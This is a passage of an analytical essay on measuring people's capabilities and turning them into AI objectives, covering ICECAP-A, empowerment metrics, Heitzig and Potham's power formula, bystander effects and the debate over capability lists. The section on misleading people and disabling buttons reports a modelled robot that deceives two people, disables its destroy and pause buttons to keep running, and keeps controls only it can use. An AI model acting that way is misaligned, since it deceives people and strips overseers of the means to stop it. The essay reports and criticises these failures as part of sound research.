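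An AI system whose target is a functioning, such as being well nourished, can also raise its score by overriding people's choices. For example, pressing food on someone who is fasting would count as a success.

### Asking people what they can do

Health researchers have developed questionnaires to measure capability directly. One of the best known, ICECAP-A, covers five areas: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For each area, people choose one of four answers, ranging from no capability to full capability. The answers are combined into a score from 0 to 1, using weights based on the views of the British public. *Measuring capabilities in health and physical activity promotion* (2021), a systematic review, reports that ICECAP-A was developed from interviews with the people it was meant for, while OCAP, which was shortened to make OCAP-18, was based on Nussbaum's largely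 theoretical criteria.

People can mostly answer questions about their capabilities. Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013), in *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, had 34 people think aloud while they filled in ICECAP-A. They made errors in 3.5% of the 170 answers and struggled with another 5.9%. One participant said they could be independent in many things but, by choice, were probably independent in only a few, which is the distinction between ability and actual behaviour that the questionnaire relies on.

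But many participants described what they did instead of what they could do. One man wondered whether "I can have" a lot of love meant he was worthy of it, then reported how much he had. Participants also disagreed about what limits a capability, so two people with identical lives could get different scores. Some counted family commitments as a constraint on their independence, while others saw them as a choice. Some thought about the present, and others about what they might manage one day.

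Capability scores are fairly stable over short periods. Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014) gave people the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and found the answers moderately consistent, though somewhat less so than answers about health (*Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population*).

Stable answers can still reflect adaptation. Chitra might report that she can achieve in all areas of life because she has never imagined most of them. *Quality of life in a broader perspective* concludes that we need an external standard to judge whether someone's situation should improve, but a questionnaire relies on the person's own judgment. *Braving the waves*, a study of seven European countries during the pandemic, accordingly calls capability well-being "a class of subjective measures".

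The think-aloud interviews give some reassurance, because older people changed what they meant by achievement, from careers to hobbies and family, but didn't seem to lower their standards. The same people did lower their standards on a health questionnaire. A 77-year-old who had to sit down every half hour reported no problems with mobility, remarking that others were worse off. However, few participants were in very poor health.

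Ubels and Schlander (2023), in *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences*, looked for adaptation by testing whether ICECAP-A answers were related to the underlying capability in the same way in different groups. They used answers from 6,845 people in five countries. The results supported comparing average scores between healthy people and people with conditions such as cancer or depression, and between groups that differed in age, gender or education. But Ubels and Schlander warn that passing the test is not evidence that nobody has adapted. If everyone with arthritis shifted all their answers up by a similar amount, the test might not detect it. They also cite an earlier study of dermatology patients in which ICECAP-A failed the test across age groups.

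Researchers have mostly validated capability questionnaires, including OCAP, by checking that the scores correlate with those from other questionnaires about health or well-being. This can't reveal an error that both questionnaires share, and adaptation may well be one. A high score can also be hard to interpret. *Psychometric properties of the ICECAP-SCM capability-wellbeing measure in specialist palliative care units* is a study of a capability questionnaire for palliative care, given to patients in Austria. Between 67% and 85% of them chose the top answer in every area except physical and emotional suffering, perhaps because their care was excellent or because they no longer expected much.

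Having an outsider fill in the questionnaire doesn't help. In *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, Kinghorn and Afentou (2020) gave members of the public short descriptions of four invented people and asked them to answer on each one's behalf. Scores for a 68-year-old with dementia who lived alone ranged from 0 to 0.93. Some participants judged the facts, while others tried to answer as the person would. One said that a depressed 19-year-old would give the lowest answers, but that an outsider might choose the third or fourth level. People who knew the person might agree more closely, but these scores would not meet the requirement that others be able to check them.

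Using the questionnaire in different countries is another difficulty. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* used a Chinese version that replaces "love/friendship" with "kindness", and scored it with British weights because no Chinese ones existed.

### Inferring options from circumstances

The remaining workaround is to calculate what people can do from their resources and conversion factors, which is how we arrived at Ana's 4 without asking how free she felt. Ratti and Graves recommend a similar approach for auditing medical AI tools. An auditor would ask which capability a tool is supposed to expand, and then whether patients have the conversion factors they need to benefit, such as the ability to read an app's explanation of their diagnosis.

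This approach fits public justification best because outsiders can check incomes, fares and ramps. It also doesn't depend on Chitra's expectations. But someone has to know every factor that matters, and records omit many. A city's database may list a bus route as accessible even though its drivers won't wait for wheelchair users, or show that a woman has a bus pass but not that her husband forbids her to travel.

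A capability measure is also hard to validate, because researchers can compare the calculated options only with what people do and what they say they could do. Applying London and Heidari's second condition tends to require self-report too, since $v$ describes a person's own considered goals and she is usually the best source on those.

Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues expect people to cope better with concrete questions, such as whether they can walk to the shops, than with questions about achievement or independence. Concrete answers are also easier to check. If Ana says she can't use the number 9 bus because the driver never lowers the ramp, an official can go to the stop and watch.

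## Counting a person's options as a computable objective

An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day needs a number it can calculate. Some AI researchers have proposed using empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Calculating it requires a model of how the world responds to what people do, but it doesn't require a questionnaire, a list of important functionings, or knowledge of what anyone wants.

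### Influence in bits

Suppose four buses stop outside Ana's home and each goes to a different place. If we know only that she boarded one of them, she could be in any of four places an hour later. Once we learn which bus she took, we know where she is. Her choice carries 2 bits of information, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one of four places.

If two of the buses go to the same place, Ana can choose among only three destinations, and her empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. If the drivers ignore their signs and pick destinations at random, her empowerment falls to 0. She may still end up in any of the four places, but her choice of bus doesn't affect which one.

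Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. A person's empowerment in situation $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} \big[\, H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \,\big],$$

where $H(S' \mid s)$ is our uncertainty about the later state $S'$, and $H(S' \mid A, s)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know her action $A$. The maximum is over all the ways she could spread her choices among her actions, so the formula describes what she could do rather than what she usually does. Ana has 2 bits even if she takes the number 9 every day. In this respect empowerment resembles Sen's capability sets, which also include options a person never takes.

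### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

An assistive robot usually has to work out what a person is trying to do before it can help. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed training the robot to raise the person's empowerment instead. In their illustration, a robot controls four doors, labelled A to D, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal opens B by mistake, while one that raises her empowerment opens both B and C. The second robot leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

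One test used a small grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see her goal. When the blocks surrounded her in the centre of the grid, an assistant that tried to increase her options freed her to reach her goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that inferred her goal from her movements also succeeded every time when it had only two candidate goals and one was right, and it was faster, averaging 2.6 steps against 4.8. But its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was right, and to 50% when it treated every square as a candidate. It sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck.

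Du and colleagues ran a study in which real people steered a simulated lunar lander. Exact empowerment took too long to compute, so they used a rough substitute, the spread of the states that random actions lead to. Assistants trained on this measure learned to steady the lander, and users succeeded more often.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to larger problems, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. It measured effective empowerment, the influence a person's actions have given how she actually behaves. This is easier to estimate because the assistant can learn it from watching her, but it no longer resembles capability. If Ana takes the number 9 bus every day, her effective empowerment at the bus stop is 0, because a choice that never varies carries no information.

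Myers and colleagues also proved that effective empowerment over a long enough horizon sets a lower bound on the (squared) reward that people obtain on average. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world, and that a person could eventually reach any state. The first assumption is strong. Ana wants to reach the chemist far more often than the far corner of a car park, and an assistant could increase her effective empowerment by giving her much more influence over car parks, which would rarely help her get what she wants.

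### Counting goals within reach

Both projects concerned an assistant and one person. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective for an AI system that affects many people. They count goals rather than distinguishable outcomes. A goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in, such as all the states in which she is at the library. The system never guesses which goals she actually has. For each possible goal $g$, it estimates the chance $V_g$ that she would reach it if she had it, and her power in bits is

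$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which gives these results:

| What the person can do | Sum of squared chances | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two outcomes, each for sure | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Nothing; one outcome happens whatever she does | 1 | 0 bits |
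| Reach any of four outcomes with a chance of one half | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 0 bits |
| Nothing; chance picks one of four outcomes | 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 | −2 bits |

With an exponent of 1, four 50% chances would be worth as much as two certainties. An exponent of 2 also makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who fully controls which of four outcomes happens has 2 bits, and someone has −2 bits if chance alone decides.

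The chances depend on how the system expects people to behave. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people act partly from habit, make mistakes, and rely on others to follow social norms. They also plan for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make commitments. Suppose the robot can do task A or task B for Ana, who has two buttons. If it does one of the tasks without asking, her power is 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't label them, she can only guess, so she has an even chance of getting the task she wants and her power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, and she never presses the wrong one, her power is 1 bit.

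### Adding up several people's power

The next step is to combine everyone's power into one score. Heitzig and Potham use a sum over people,

$$-\sum_{h} 2^{-\xi W_h},$$

where $W_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ (xi) sets how much extra weight people with little power get. A further exponent, which leaves the ranking of single moments unchanged, discourages the system from sacrificing people's power at one time to increase it at another.

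When $\xi = 1$, each person contributes minus one divided by their effective number of options, $2^{W}$. Suppose Ana has 2 effective options, Chitra has 4 and Ben has 64, and the city's system can give two more to one of them. Ana's contribution would rise from −1/2 to −1/4, a gain of 0.25. Chitra's would rise from −1/4 to −1/6, a gain of about 0.08, and Ben's would barely change, so the system gives the options to Ana.

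Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ because it stops the system from taking away one person's last choice to benefit another. Two people with 1 bit each together score −1/2 − 1/2 = −1. If one drops to 0 bits and the other rises to 10 bits (about a thousand options), the score falls to about −1.001, and no further gain to the second person could bring it back to −1.

This protection holds against the gains of only one other person. The 2026 sequel by the same researchers, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the formula from axioms and proves that a person's last bit of choice (two options) is safe from the gains of $k$ others, who also start with 1 bit each, if $k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, $k$ can be at most 1. For example, three people with two options each have a total score of −1.5. If one of them loses her choice and the other two get five options each,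 the score rises to −1 − 1/5 − 1/5 = −1.4, so the system would make the trade.

To keep the gains of a million others from outweighing one person's loss of her last choice, $\xi$ would have to be about 20. Someone with 1 bit less than her neighbour would then count about a million times as much in the sum, and the system would attend almost only to the least powerful. The axioms require only that $\xi$ be positive, so whoever sets it decides how many people's gains can justify taking away one person's last choice.

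### Menus, confirmations and a locked door

An assistant that maximised the original version of empowerment would give people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot wouldn't, because its model allows for mistakes. Suppose Ana faces a menu of $k$ options, and $\beta$ (beta) measures how reliably she picks the one she wants. Her chance of picking it is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, which falls as the menu grows. Her power is highest at

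$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

For $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about 19 options and gives her 2.4 bits. A menu of 5 gives 1.8 bits, and a menu of 100 gives 1.5.

Avoiding enormous menus is sensible, but the optimum is odd. Ana gets the option she wants only 53% of the time with 19 options, compared with 83% with 5, and many people would prefer the shorter menu. The result also depends heavily on the system's estimate of her competence. If it puts her $\beta$ at 1 instead of 3, the best menu has two options, so someone the system rates as confused would get far fewer choices than her neighbours. She could reasonably ask how it calculated that rating.

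Allowing for mistakes also makes the robot check its orders. If Ana gives the wrong command 10% of the time and discounts delayed results by 1% per step, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89 if the robot acts at once, 0.96 if it asks her to confirm once, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice. The best number of confirmations was two in the 2025 paper, but it is one in the sequel, which fully accounts for the delay. In both versions the robot eventually obeys, because a command it never carried out would give Ana no power.

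Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and received no reward for opening the door or for getting the person anywhere in particular. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. This is encouraging because moving aside is easy to overlook. But with only one person, the experiment didn't test how the formula weighs people against one another.

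### Misleading people and disabling buttons

Heitzig and Potham also looked for ways in which their objective could go wrong, and found several. One is deception. Suppose two people each decide whether to cooperate. Their chances of reaching their goals are as follows:

| | Other cooperates | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't | 1 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by not cooperating if they expect the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if they expect the other not to. If both have accurate expectations, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. Their chances are then 1/3 and 1, and with $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$ the score is −9 − 1 = −10. If the robot can make each of them believe that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate and each has a chance of 3/4. This raises the score to about −3.6, so the robot misleads them.

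Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better result might justify the deception, though they also propose a penalty for false beliefs about what other people will do. The deception fails the test of public justification. It works only while neither person knows how the robot makes decisions, so the robot's operators couldn't explain the policy to the people it affects without undermining it.

The objective also gives the robot a reason to keep running, because people lose its help when it stops. In one calculation, a person has 100 effective options with the robot's help, and at each step the robot expects a 1% chance that she will pause it and a 1% chance that she will destroy it. The robot disables the destroy button but usually leaves the pause button working. It disables both if she would have only about one option without it. If the chance that she will destroy it is only 0.1%, it leaves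 both buttons working as long as she would still have about 92 options without it.

In the 2026 version, where the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100, the robot generally leaves the pause button on only while she is likely to use it less than about once in 11 steps. People who often want to stop the robot are therefore the most likely to lose the means to do so. This is a serious defect in a system meant to keep people in control, even though the robot disables the button for the sake of their future options.

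In a third example, a robot can give someone a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her an extra option, but taking it destroys the rest. If she has 100 options, a far-sighted robot will give her the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below about one in a million per step. Few people would object to that, but the same reasoning counts against helping a novice take permanent religious vows, or helping anyone make a commitment that rules out other ways of living. People often value such commitments because they are binding, but in a count of future options they appear mainly as losses.

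The robot may also end up with more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham imagine it opening boxes of switches, where only the robot can read the labels on most of the switches. It gives people the switches they can use and keeps the rest, because handing those over would delay opening the next box. A research system whose discoveries only it can understand would be in a similar position.

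Heitzig and Potham point out that these effects occur only when they increase people's power as the formula measures it, so it is unclear whether the effects are undesirable. This assumes that the formula measures power correctly, which the pause button gives good reason to doubt. They do take the risk of error seriously. Their robot favours high-scoring actions rather than always choosing the highest-scoring one, partly because the metric may miss important aspects of power. They also call for independent researchers to look for further faults.

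### What happens to bystanders

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how an assistant that serves only its user affects bystanders, such as a pedestrian whom a delivery robot forces off the pavement. They built 5-by-5 grids containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal, and when they reached it, a new one appeared elsewhere.

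Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Then they measured how much influence the bystander had over where she would be three steps later. If she had less than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random, they counted her as disempowered. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and this happened in the following shares of them:

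| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference for the first two kinds of assistant, but a large one for the other two. Yang and colleagues think the freezing power had such different effects because the objectives account for the bystander's movements differently. An assistant that infers goals treats those movements as interference with the user's progress, which it can remove by freezing her. The empowerment calculation already assumes that she moves at random, so the assistant gains less from stopping her. If this explanation is right, the lower rate comes from a modelling assumption and not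 from any regard for the bystander, so a different way of calculating the user's empowerment might remove the advantage.

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed in it until the user came that way. In some layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant didn't free her because the user had no reason to go there.

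The last case shows how much the rates depend on the baseline. An assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes free the trapped bystander by accident, so leaving her there counts as disempowering her if the baseline is random movement, but not if the baseline is having no assistant. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding in advance whether an assistant wrongs her by not freeing her when it easily could, which is a moral question.

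Including the bystander in the objective helped bystanders somewhat. In a separate set of 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders also reached more of their goals, but users reached significantly fewer.

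Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and acknowledged that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. A plain sum treats a bit as equally valuable to everyone, so taking 1 bit from someone who has only 1 to give 2 bits to someone who has 10 would count as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham's formula rules out that trade, so it better protects a bystander with few options. It would also make the assistant less useful to a user who already had many options, and the people who buy assistants might not accept that. Both approaches need a good model of what each bystander can do, which is hard to get in a crowded street.

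### Does more options mean more freedom?

So far we have assumed that a person with more options within reach is better off, at least in one important respect. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu examined what it would take to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. They considered three conditions:

1. If two people have only one option each, they have equal freedom, whatever the options are.
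2. Having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only consistent ranking that meets all three conditions is the one that counts the options. The proof is short. The first condition makes any single option as good as any other. The third lets us add the same further options to both sides and keep them equal, so swapping one option for another never changes a set's rank, and all sets of the same size are equal. The second and third conditions together imply that an extra option always makes a set better.

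The result is hard to accept, even though each condition sounds harmless. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only by blue car. They have equal freedom under the first condition. If we offer both of them a red car, the third condition requires that they still have equal freedom, although one can choose between a train and a car while the other can choose only the colour of her car. Pattanaik and Xu saw this as a reason to doubt the third condition, because how much freedom an option adds depends on what else is available.

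Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the same ranking as simple counting whenever people can reach their goals with certainty, since someone with $k$ such goals has $\log_2 k$ bits. The axioms in the 2026 paper also resemble the three conditions. A person's power must not depend on which goals she can reach, it must rise whenever her chance of reaching any goal rises, and a goal she can reach equally well in two situations must not affect how they compare. The measure improves on simple counting by allowing for chance and error but, like counting, it ignores what the options are.

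Counting options can give too much weight to trivial ones. Suppose Ana can't leave her street, and the city's system can either put ramps on the buses or give her a lamp with 16 colours. The ramps would let her choose among eight places, including her home, which gives her 3 bits. If the system's set of goals distinguishes the colours, the lamp gives her 4 bits, so the system buys the lamp. Sen made the related objection that a choice among three terrible options offers less freedom than a choice among three good ones.

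Counting goals without ranking their worth avoids favouring one way of life over another, which gives people who disagree about the good life some reason to accept the measure. But someone has to divide the world into goals before the counting starts, and that division isn't neutral. Suppose Ana can get to the library but not the market, and Chitra can get to the market but not the library. If the model treats the market as one place and the library as four rooms, Ana has 2 bits and Chitra has 0. If it instead divides the market into four parts and treats the library as one place, the scores are reversed. The system would then help a different person, although neither person's life has changed.

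Including details that nobody controls can also change a person's sum. If Ana can certainly get to the library, that goal adds 1 to her sum. Suppose the model replaces it with two goals, being at the library in the rain and being there in dry weather, and each kind of weather is equally likely. Her chance of reaching each goal is one half, so with $\zeta = 2$ they add only 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. She seems to have lost power because the model now records the weather. If every goal of every person were split in the same way, all the sums would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. But real models describe some parts of life in much more detail than others, so the ranking can change.

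Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen or manipulated set of goals could distort the results. Their 2026 paper considers treating every state in the system's model as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. This removes one opportunity for manipulation but makes the results depend on how finely the model divides the world into states. In 2025 they rejected a similar proposal, partly because refining the model would change its results.

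Another remedy is to give the goals different weights. Heitzig and Potham consider this in the 2025 paper to mark some goals as more plausible than others, and they hope to derive the possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general. Weights could solve the lamp problem. If each of the lamp's colours had almost no weight and reaching the chemist had a large one, the system would buy the ramps. But those weights would be a judgement about what matters in a person's life, and Ana, Ben and Chitra might not agree on them.

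## Which goods belong on the list, and who decides

The city's system needs a list of the goods that count before it can rank ramps above a lamp with 16 colours. Philosophers who compare people by capabilities have long disagreed about who should write that list. Martha Nussbaum wrote one and argues for it. Sen declines to write a permanent list and wants public discussion to decide what belongs on it each time. Ingrid Robeyns proposes rules for drawing up a list openly.

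### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires and lists ten capabilities. She argues that a society, however rich, is not fully just unless it guarantees every citizen a minimum level of each.

| Capability | What a person must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Life | Live a human life of normal length |
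| Bodily health | Be healthy, well fed and adequately housed |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, and make her own choices about sex and reproduction |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Use her mind, with an adequate education and freedom of expression and worship |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel gratitude, without fear and anxiety blighting her development |
| Practical reason | Form her own idea of a good life and plan for it |
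| Affiliation | Live with and care about others, and have the standing of an equal |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh and enjoy recreation |
| Control over her environment | Take part in politics, own property and seek work on equal terms |

Nussbaum thinks Sen needs a list because his appeals to freedom are too vague. Freedoms conflict, as when a factory's freedom to pollute limits everyone else's freedom to enjoy clean air. Some, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust in themselves, and others are trivial. Motorcyclists might pay a lot for the freedom to ride without a helmet, and many citizens would pay very little for the vote. She holds that only the vote is a matter of justice. If she is right, we can't identify the freedoms that matter by measuring willingness to pay or counting options.

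This is a good argument that a theory of justice needs some content, but it doesn't show that the content should be these ten items. Nussbaum treats the list as open to revision and keeps the items abstract so that each country's citizens, legislatures and courts can work out the details. A free-speech rule that suits Germany, for example, might be too restrictive in the United States.

A developer using Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities would have to choose a measure and a minimum for each one. School records and property registers cover parts of two capabilities, but no register covers play or grief. The developer would also have to keep the ten scores separate, because Nussbaum regards neglecting one capability to promote the others as an injustice.

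Nussbaum (2014) concedes that no nation fully meets the list's demands, so a system required to bring everyone above every minimum would have no permissible option. A more workable rule would forbid it to push anyone below a minimum, or further below one. The developer would also need a rule for deciding whom to help first. If Ana can't get around and Chitra can't afford decent housing, both are below a minimum, and the list doesn't rank their claims.

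### Sen's case for leaving the list open

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, accepts lists of capabilities made for a particular purpose, and has written several. He objects to a "cemented" list that theorists fix for every purpose and all time, because any capability left off it would get zero weight in every future evaluation.

In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) warns against building a "mausoleum" for a final list of capabilities, and he gives three reasons. First, the right list depends on its use. The Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that he helped design, covers very few capabilities because its designers had to calculate it from available statistics. Second, circumstances change. When India became independent in 1947, it could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health, but internet access has since become important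 to all Indians. Third, people learn from discussion. Feminist economists drew attention to the freedom not to have a fixed family role imposed, which earlier writers had barely recognised.

Nussbaum replies that some matters are too important to leave to a nation's traditions. She argues that girls have a claim to education even where most people deny it, and that Gandhi and Martin Luther King were right before the public agreed with them. But Sen requires a claim to survive open and informed scrutiny, including by outsiders, so he wouldn't simply accept a society's current beliefs. Nor does he defer to the priorities of dominant groups in places where people aren't allowed to disagree. He would have foreigners examine the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban and the use of the death penalty in parts of the United States.

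Sen and Nussbaum are therefore closer than they first appear. Sen calls Nussbaum's list extremely useful for specifying minimal rights. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, adds that much of the quarrel confuses the general capability approach, which no single list could fit, with its particular applications, each of which needs its own list. It is still disputed whether a sound argument is enough to justify a list. Such an argument may be enough to show that a good matters, but a developer who builds that good into a city's housing system also exercises power over the residents, and being right doesn't by itself entitle her to do that.

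Sen's approach is more practical for some systems than for others. The city could hold hearings on what its 12 units are for, repeat them every few years, and build the software so that officials can change the list. A chatbot that people around the world use for many purposes has no obvious public to consult. For such a system, a short, abstract list like Nussbaum's looks more useful, at least as a minimum.

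Even an agreed list of capabilities doesn't cover whether people are treated fairly. Women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care, so a system that equalised people's capability to live long might give men more medical attention for the same illnesses. Sen thinks that would plainly be unfair to women. Choosing better capabilities wouldn't fix this, because the unfairness lies in how the system treats people, not in what they end up able to do. A developer has to add a separate limit on how the system may treat people.

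### Drawing up a list in the open

Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, argues against a definitive list and proposes five criteria for drawing up a list. Whoever draws it up should state it explicitly and defend it, explain and justify the method used, and fit the list to its context. If the list is for collecting data or making policy, they should first draw up an ideal version and then a second one that takes account of what is feasible. The list should include everything important, without items that repeat one another.

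A developer could follow these criteria more easily than Nussbaum's or Sen's approach, since she could satisfy most of them by publishing her reasoning before release. Having two versions of the list is particularly helpful. If the city published "getting about" as the ideal item and "ramps and fares" as what it measures, residents would see that nobody is recording whether drivers stop for wheelchair users.

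But publishing a list doesn't give anyone a say in it. According to lecture notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, Robeyns and Nussbaum both propose lists to highly educated audiences, get feedback and amend them. The lecturer doubts that Robeyns would let a vote settle the matter. The philosopher Alison Jaggar makes a related criticism, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. A developer who consulted only her colleagues could meet all five criteria and still leave out whatever Ana would have mentioned.

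Byskov (2017), in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, considers it counterproductive to choose between philosophers and the public. A developer can use both by starting from a published list and asking the people affected what to add or remove. Researchers have also made lists for much narrower groups. Greco, Skordis-Worrall and colleagues (2015), in *What is a good life?*, selected capabilities for a measure of women's quality of life in rural Malawi.

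### What surveys in 22 countries can settle

Another way to avoid imposing a list is to look for goods that people almost everywhere already want. In 2017 the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed five: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, good character, and close relationships. He also required that people value each one for its own sake. He added financial and material stability as a sixth domain because people need it to sustain the other five.

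The main cross-cultural evidence comes from the Global Flourishing Study, which follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries. VanderWeele and colleagues published its first results in 2025. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) cites the study as showing that nearly every person and culture studied values these domains.

That probably overstates what the survey shows. Its questions on the six domains are mostly about how people are doing, such as how satisfied they are with life and how much they worry about monthly expenses. Someone who reports little sense of purpose may want one badly or not care, so the answers are better evidence of who has these goods than of how much people value them. VanderWeele's claim that nearly everyone wants health and good relationships is still plausible, but it rests largely on common knowledge.

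If researchers did ask people in every country what they valued, and nearly all of them named the six domains, a developer would have good reason to put those domains on a draft list. She still wouldn't know how to weigh them, or whether wanting a good gives anyone a claim to it. Most people want romantic love, but few think the city owes it to them. The survey could also miss goods left out of its questions, and in countries that suppress dissent, agreement might reflect only the views people had heard defended.

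### Whether to count how people feel

VanderWeele's list includes life satisfaction, and Nussbaum's includes being able to have pleasurable experiences and to avoid pain that serves no purpose. One reason to count feelings is that someone in despair could otherwise score highly as long as she had money, friends and the vote. Another is that outsiders misjudge how bad conditions are to live with, as the comparison between mobility and mental health problems showed.

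The argument against including feelings is that doing so brings back the old objections. If life satisfaction is on the list, Ben's score of 4 again strengthens his claim, though by less than when life satisfaction was the only measure, and Chitra's 7 weakens hers.

A developer can avoid much of this by counting particular feelings instead of overall satisfaction. Severe depression, chronic pain and constant fear are bad for people whatever their aims, so residents with different values could accept them as grounds for help, unlike Ben's disappointment with his wine cellar. Clinicians still have to rely on what patients tell them, but those reports are evidence of a condition that other people recognise as a problem and that a clinician can examine.

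Ruan and colleagues propose combining survey answers with records such as suicide rates and waiting times for mental health services, partly because surveys are too slow and expensive for companies that are adopting AI quickly. They acknowledge that some records are ambiguous. More employees may use a counselling service because they are more distressed or because the service has become easier to use, and finding out which requires asking them.

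### Faith and spiritual well-being

It is harder to agree on whether religion belongs on the list than on whether pain does. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests how well language models' answers support human flourishing, adds faith and spirituality to VanderWeele's six domains. VanderWeele treated religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like work or education, rather than a component of it.

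In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) say they added faith after the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people with an active church life tend to do better in other areas of life. The Global Flourishing Study similarly found that people who attended services more than once a week had some of the highest average happiness and life satisfaction.

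These findings don't support a separate item for faith. People who are already doing well may find it easier to attend church. And if attending does make people happier and healthier, the happiness and health scores already include that benefit, so a faith score would count it twice. Hilliard and colleagues argue more persuasively that for many religious people, communion with God is central to what flourishing means, so a list without it would omit what they care about most. But an atheist has no reason to accept that she is doing worse than her neighbour because she doesn't pray.

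Ruan and colleagues try to include both of them by defining spiritual well-being as meaning, hope, moral orientation and connection to something larger than oneself, whether religious or not. Their possible indicators include the shares of people who practise mindfulness and who are optimistic about the future. This is more inclusive, but someone who is content yet pessimistic and never meditates would still score badly, and much of the rest overlaps with emotional well-being and VanderWeele's domain of meaning and purpose.

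Nussbaum lists freedom of religion and conscience instead of faith. A nun and an atheist can both have that freedom in full. Unlike a target based on attendance at services, it also gives a system no reason to convert anybody. Nussbaum's approach seems right for a target that must be acceptable to people of different faiths and none.

Ruan and colleagues worry that a chatbot that supplies ready answers about the meaning of life may displace the slow process of working them out, or acquire a spiritual authority it doesn't deserve. A measure of legal freedom to worship would miss both harms. Researchers would have to ask people about meaning and spiritual life to detect them, which they could do in an evaluation without training the system to raise people's scores.

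### Relationships and social standing

Nearly everyone agrees that relationships matter, but they are hard to observe. Ruan and colleagues divide them into the time people spend together, the practical support they can count on, the closeness they feel, and a good that belongs to the relationship or community as a whole. Someone may have fewer people to call when she is ill without feeling any lonelier, so a loneliness survey could miss the loss.

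Public indicators are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues mention divorce rates and birth rates among possible measures. A rising divorce rate may mean that marriages are getting worse, or that women can now afford to leave violent husbands. Nussbaum would count the second as a gain in bodily integrity. Better data would require a system to monitor people's messages and visits, and many would object to that more than to being left out of the score.

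Dropping relationships altogether would be a mistake, because an AI system can damage them. Ruan and colleagues point out that a chatbot optimised for engagement competes with friends and family for people's time. A metric that covered only income and health would not register this.

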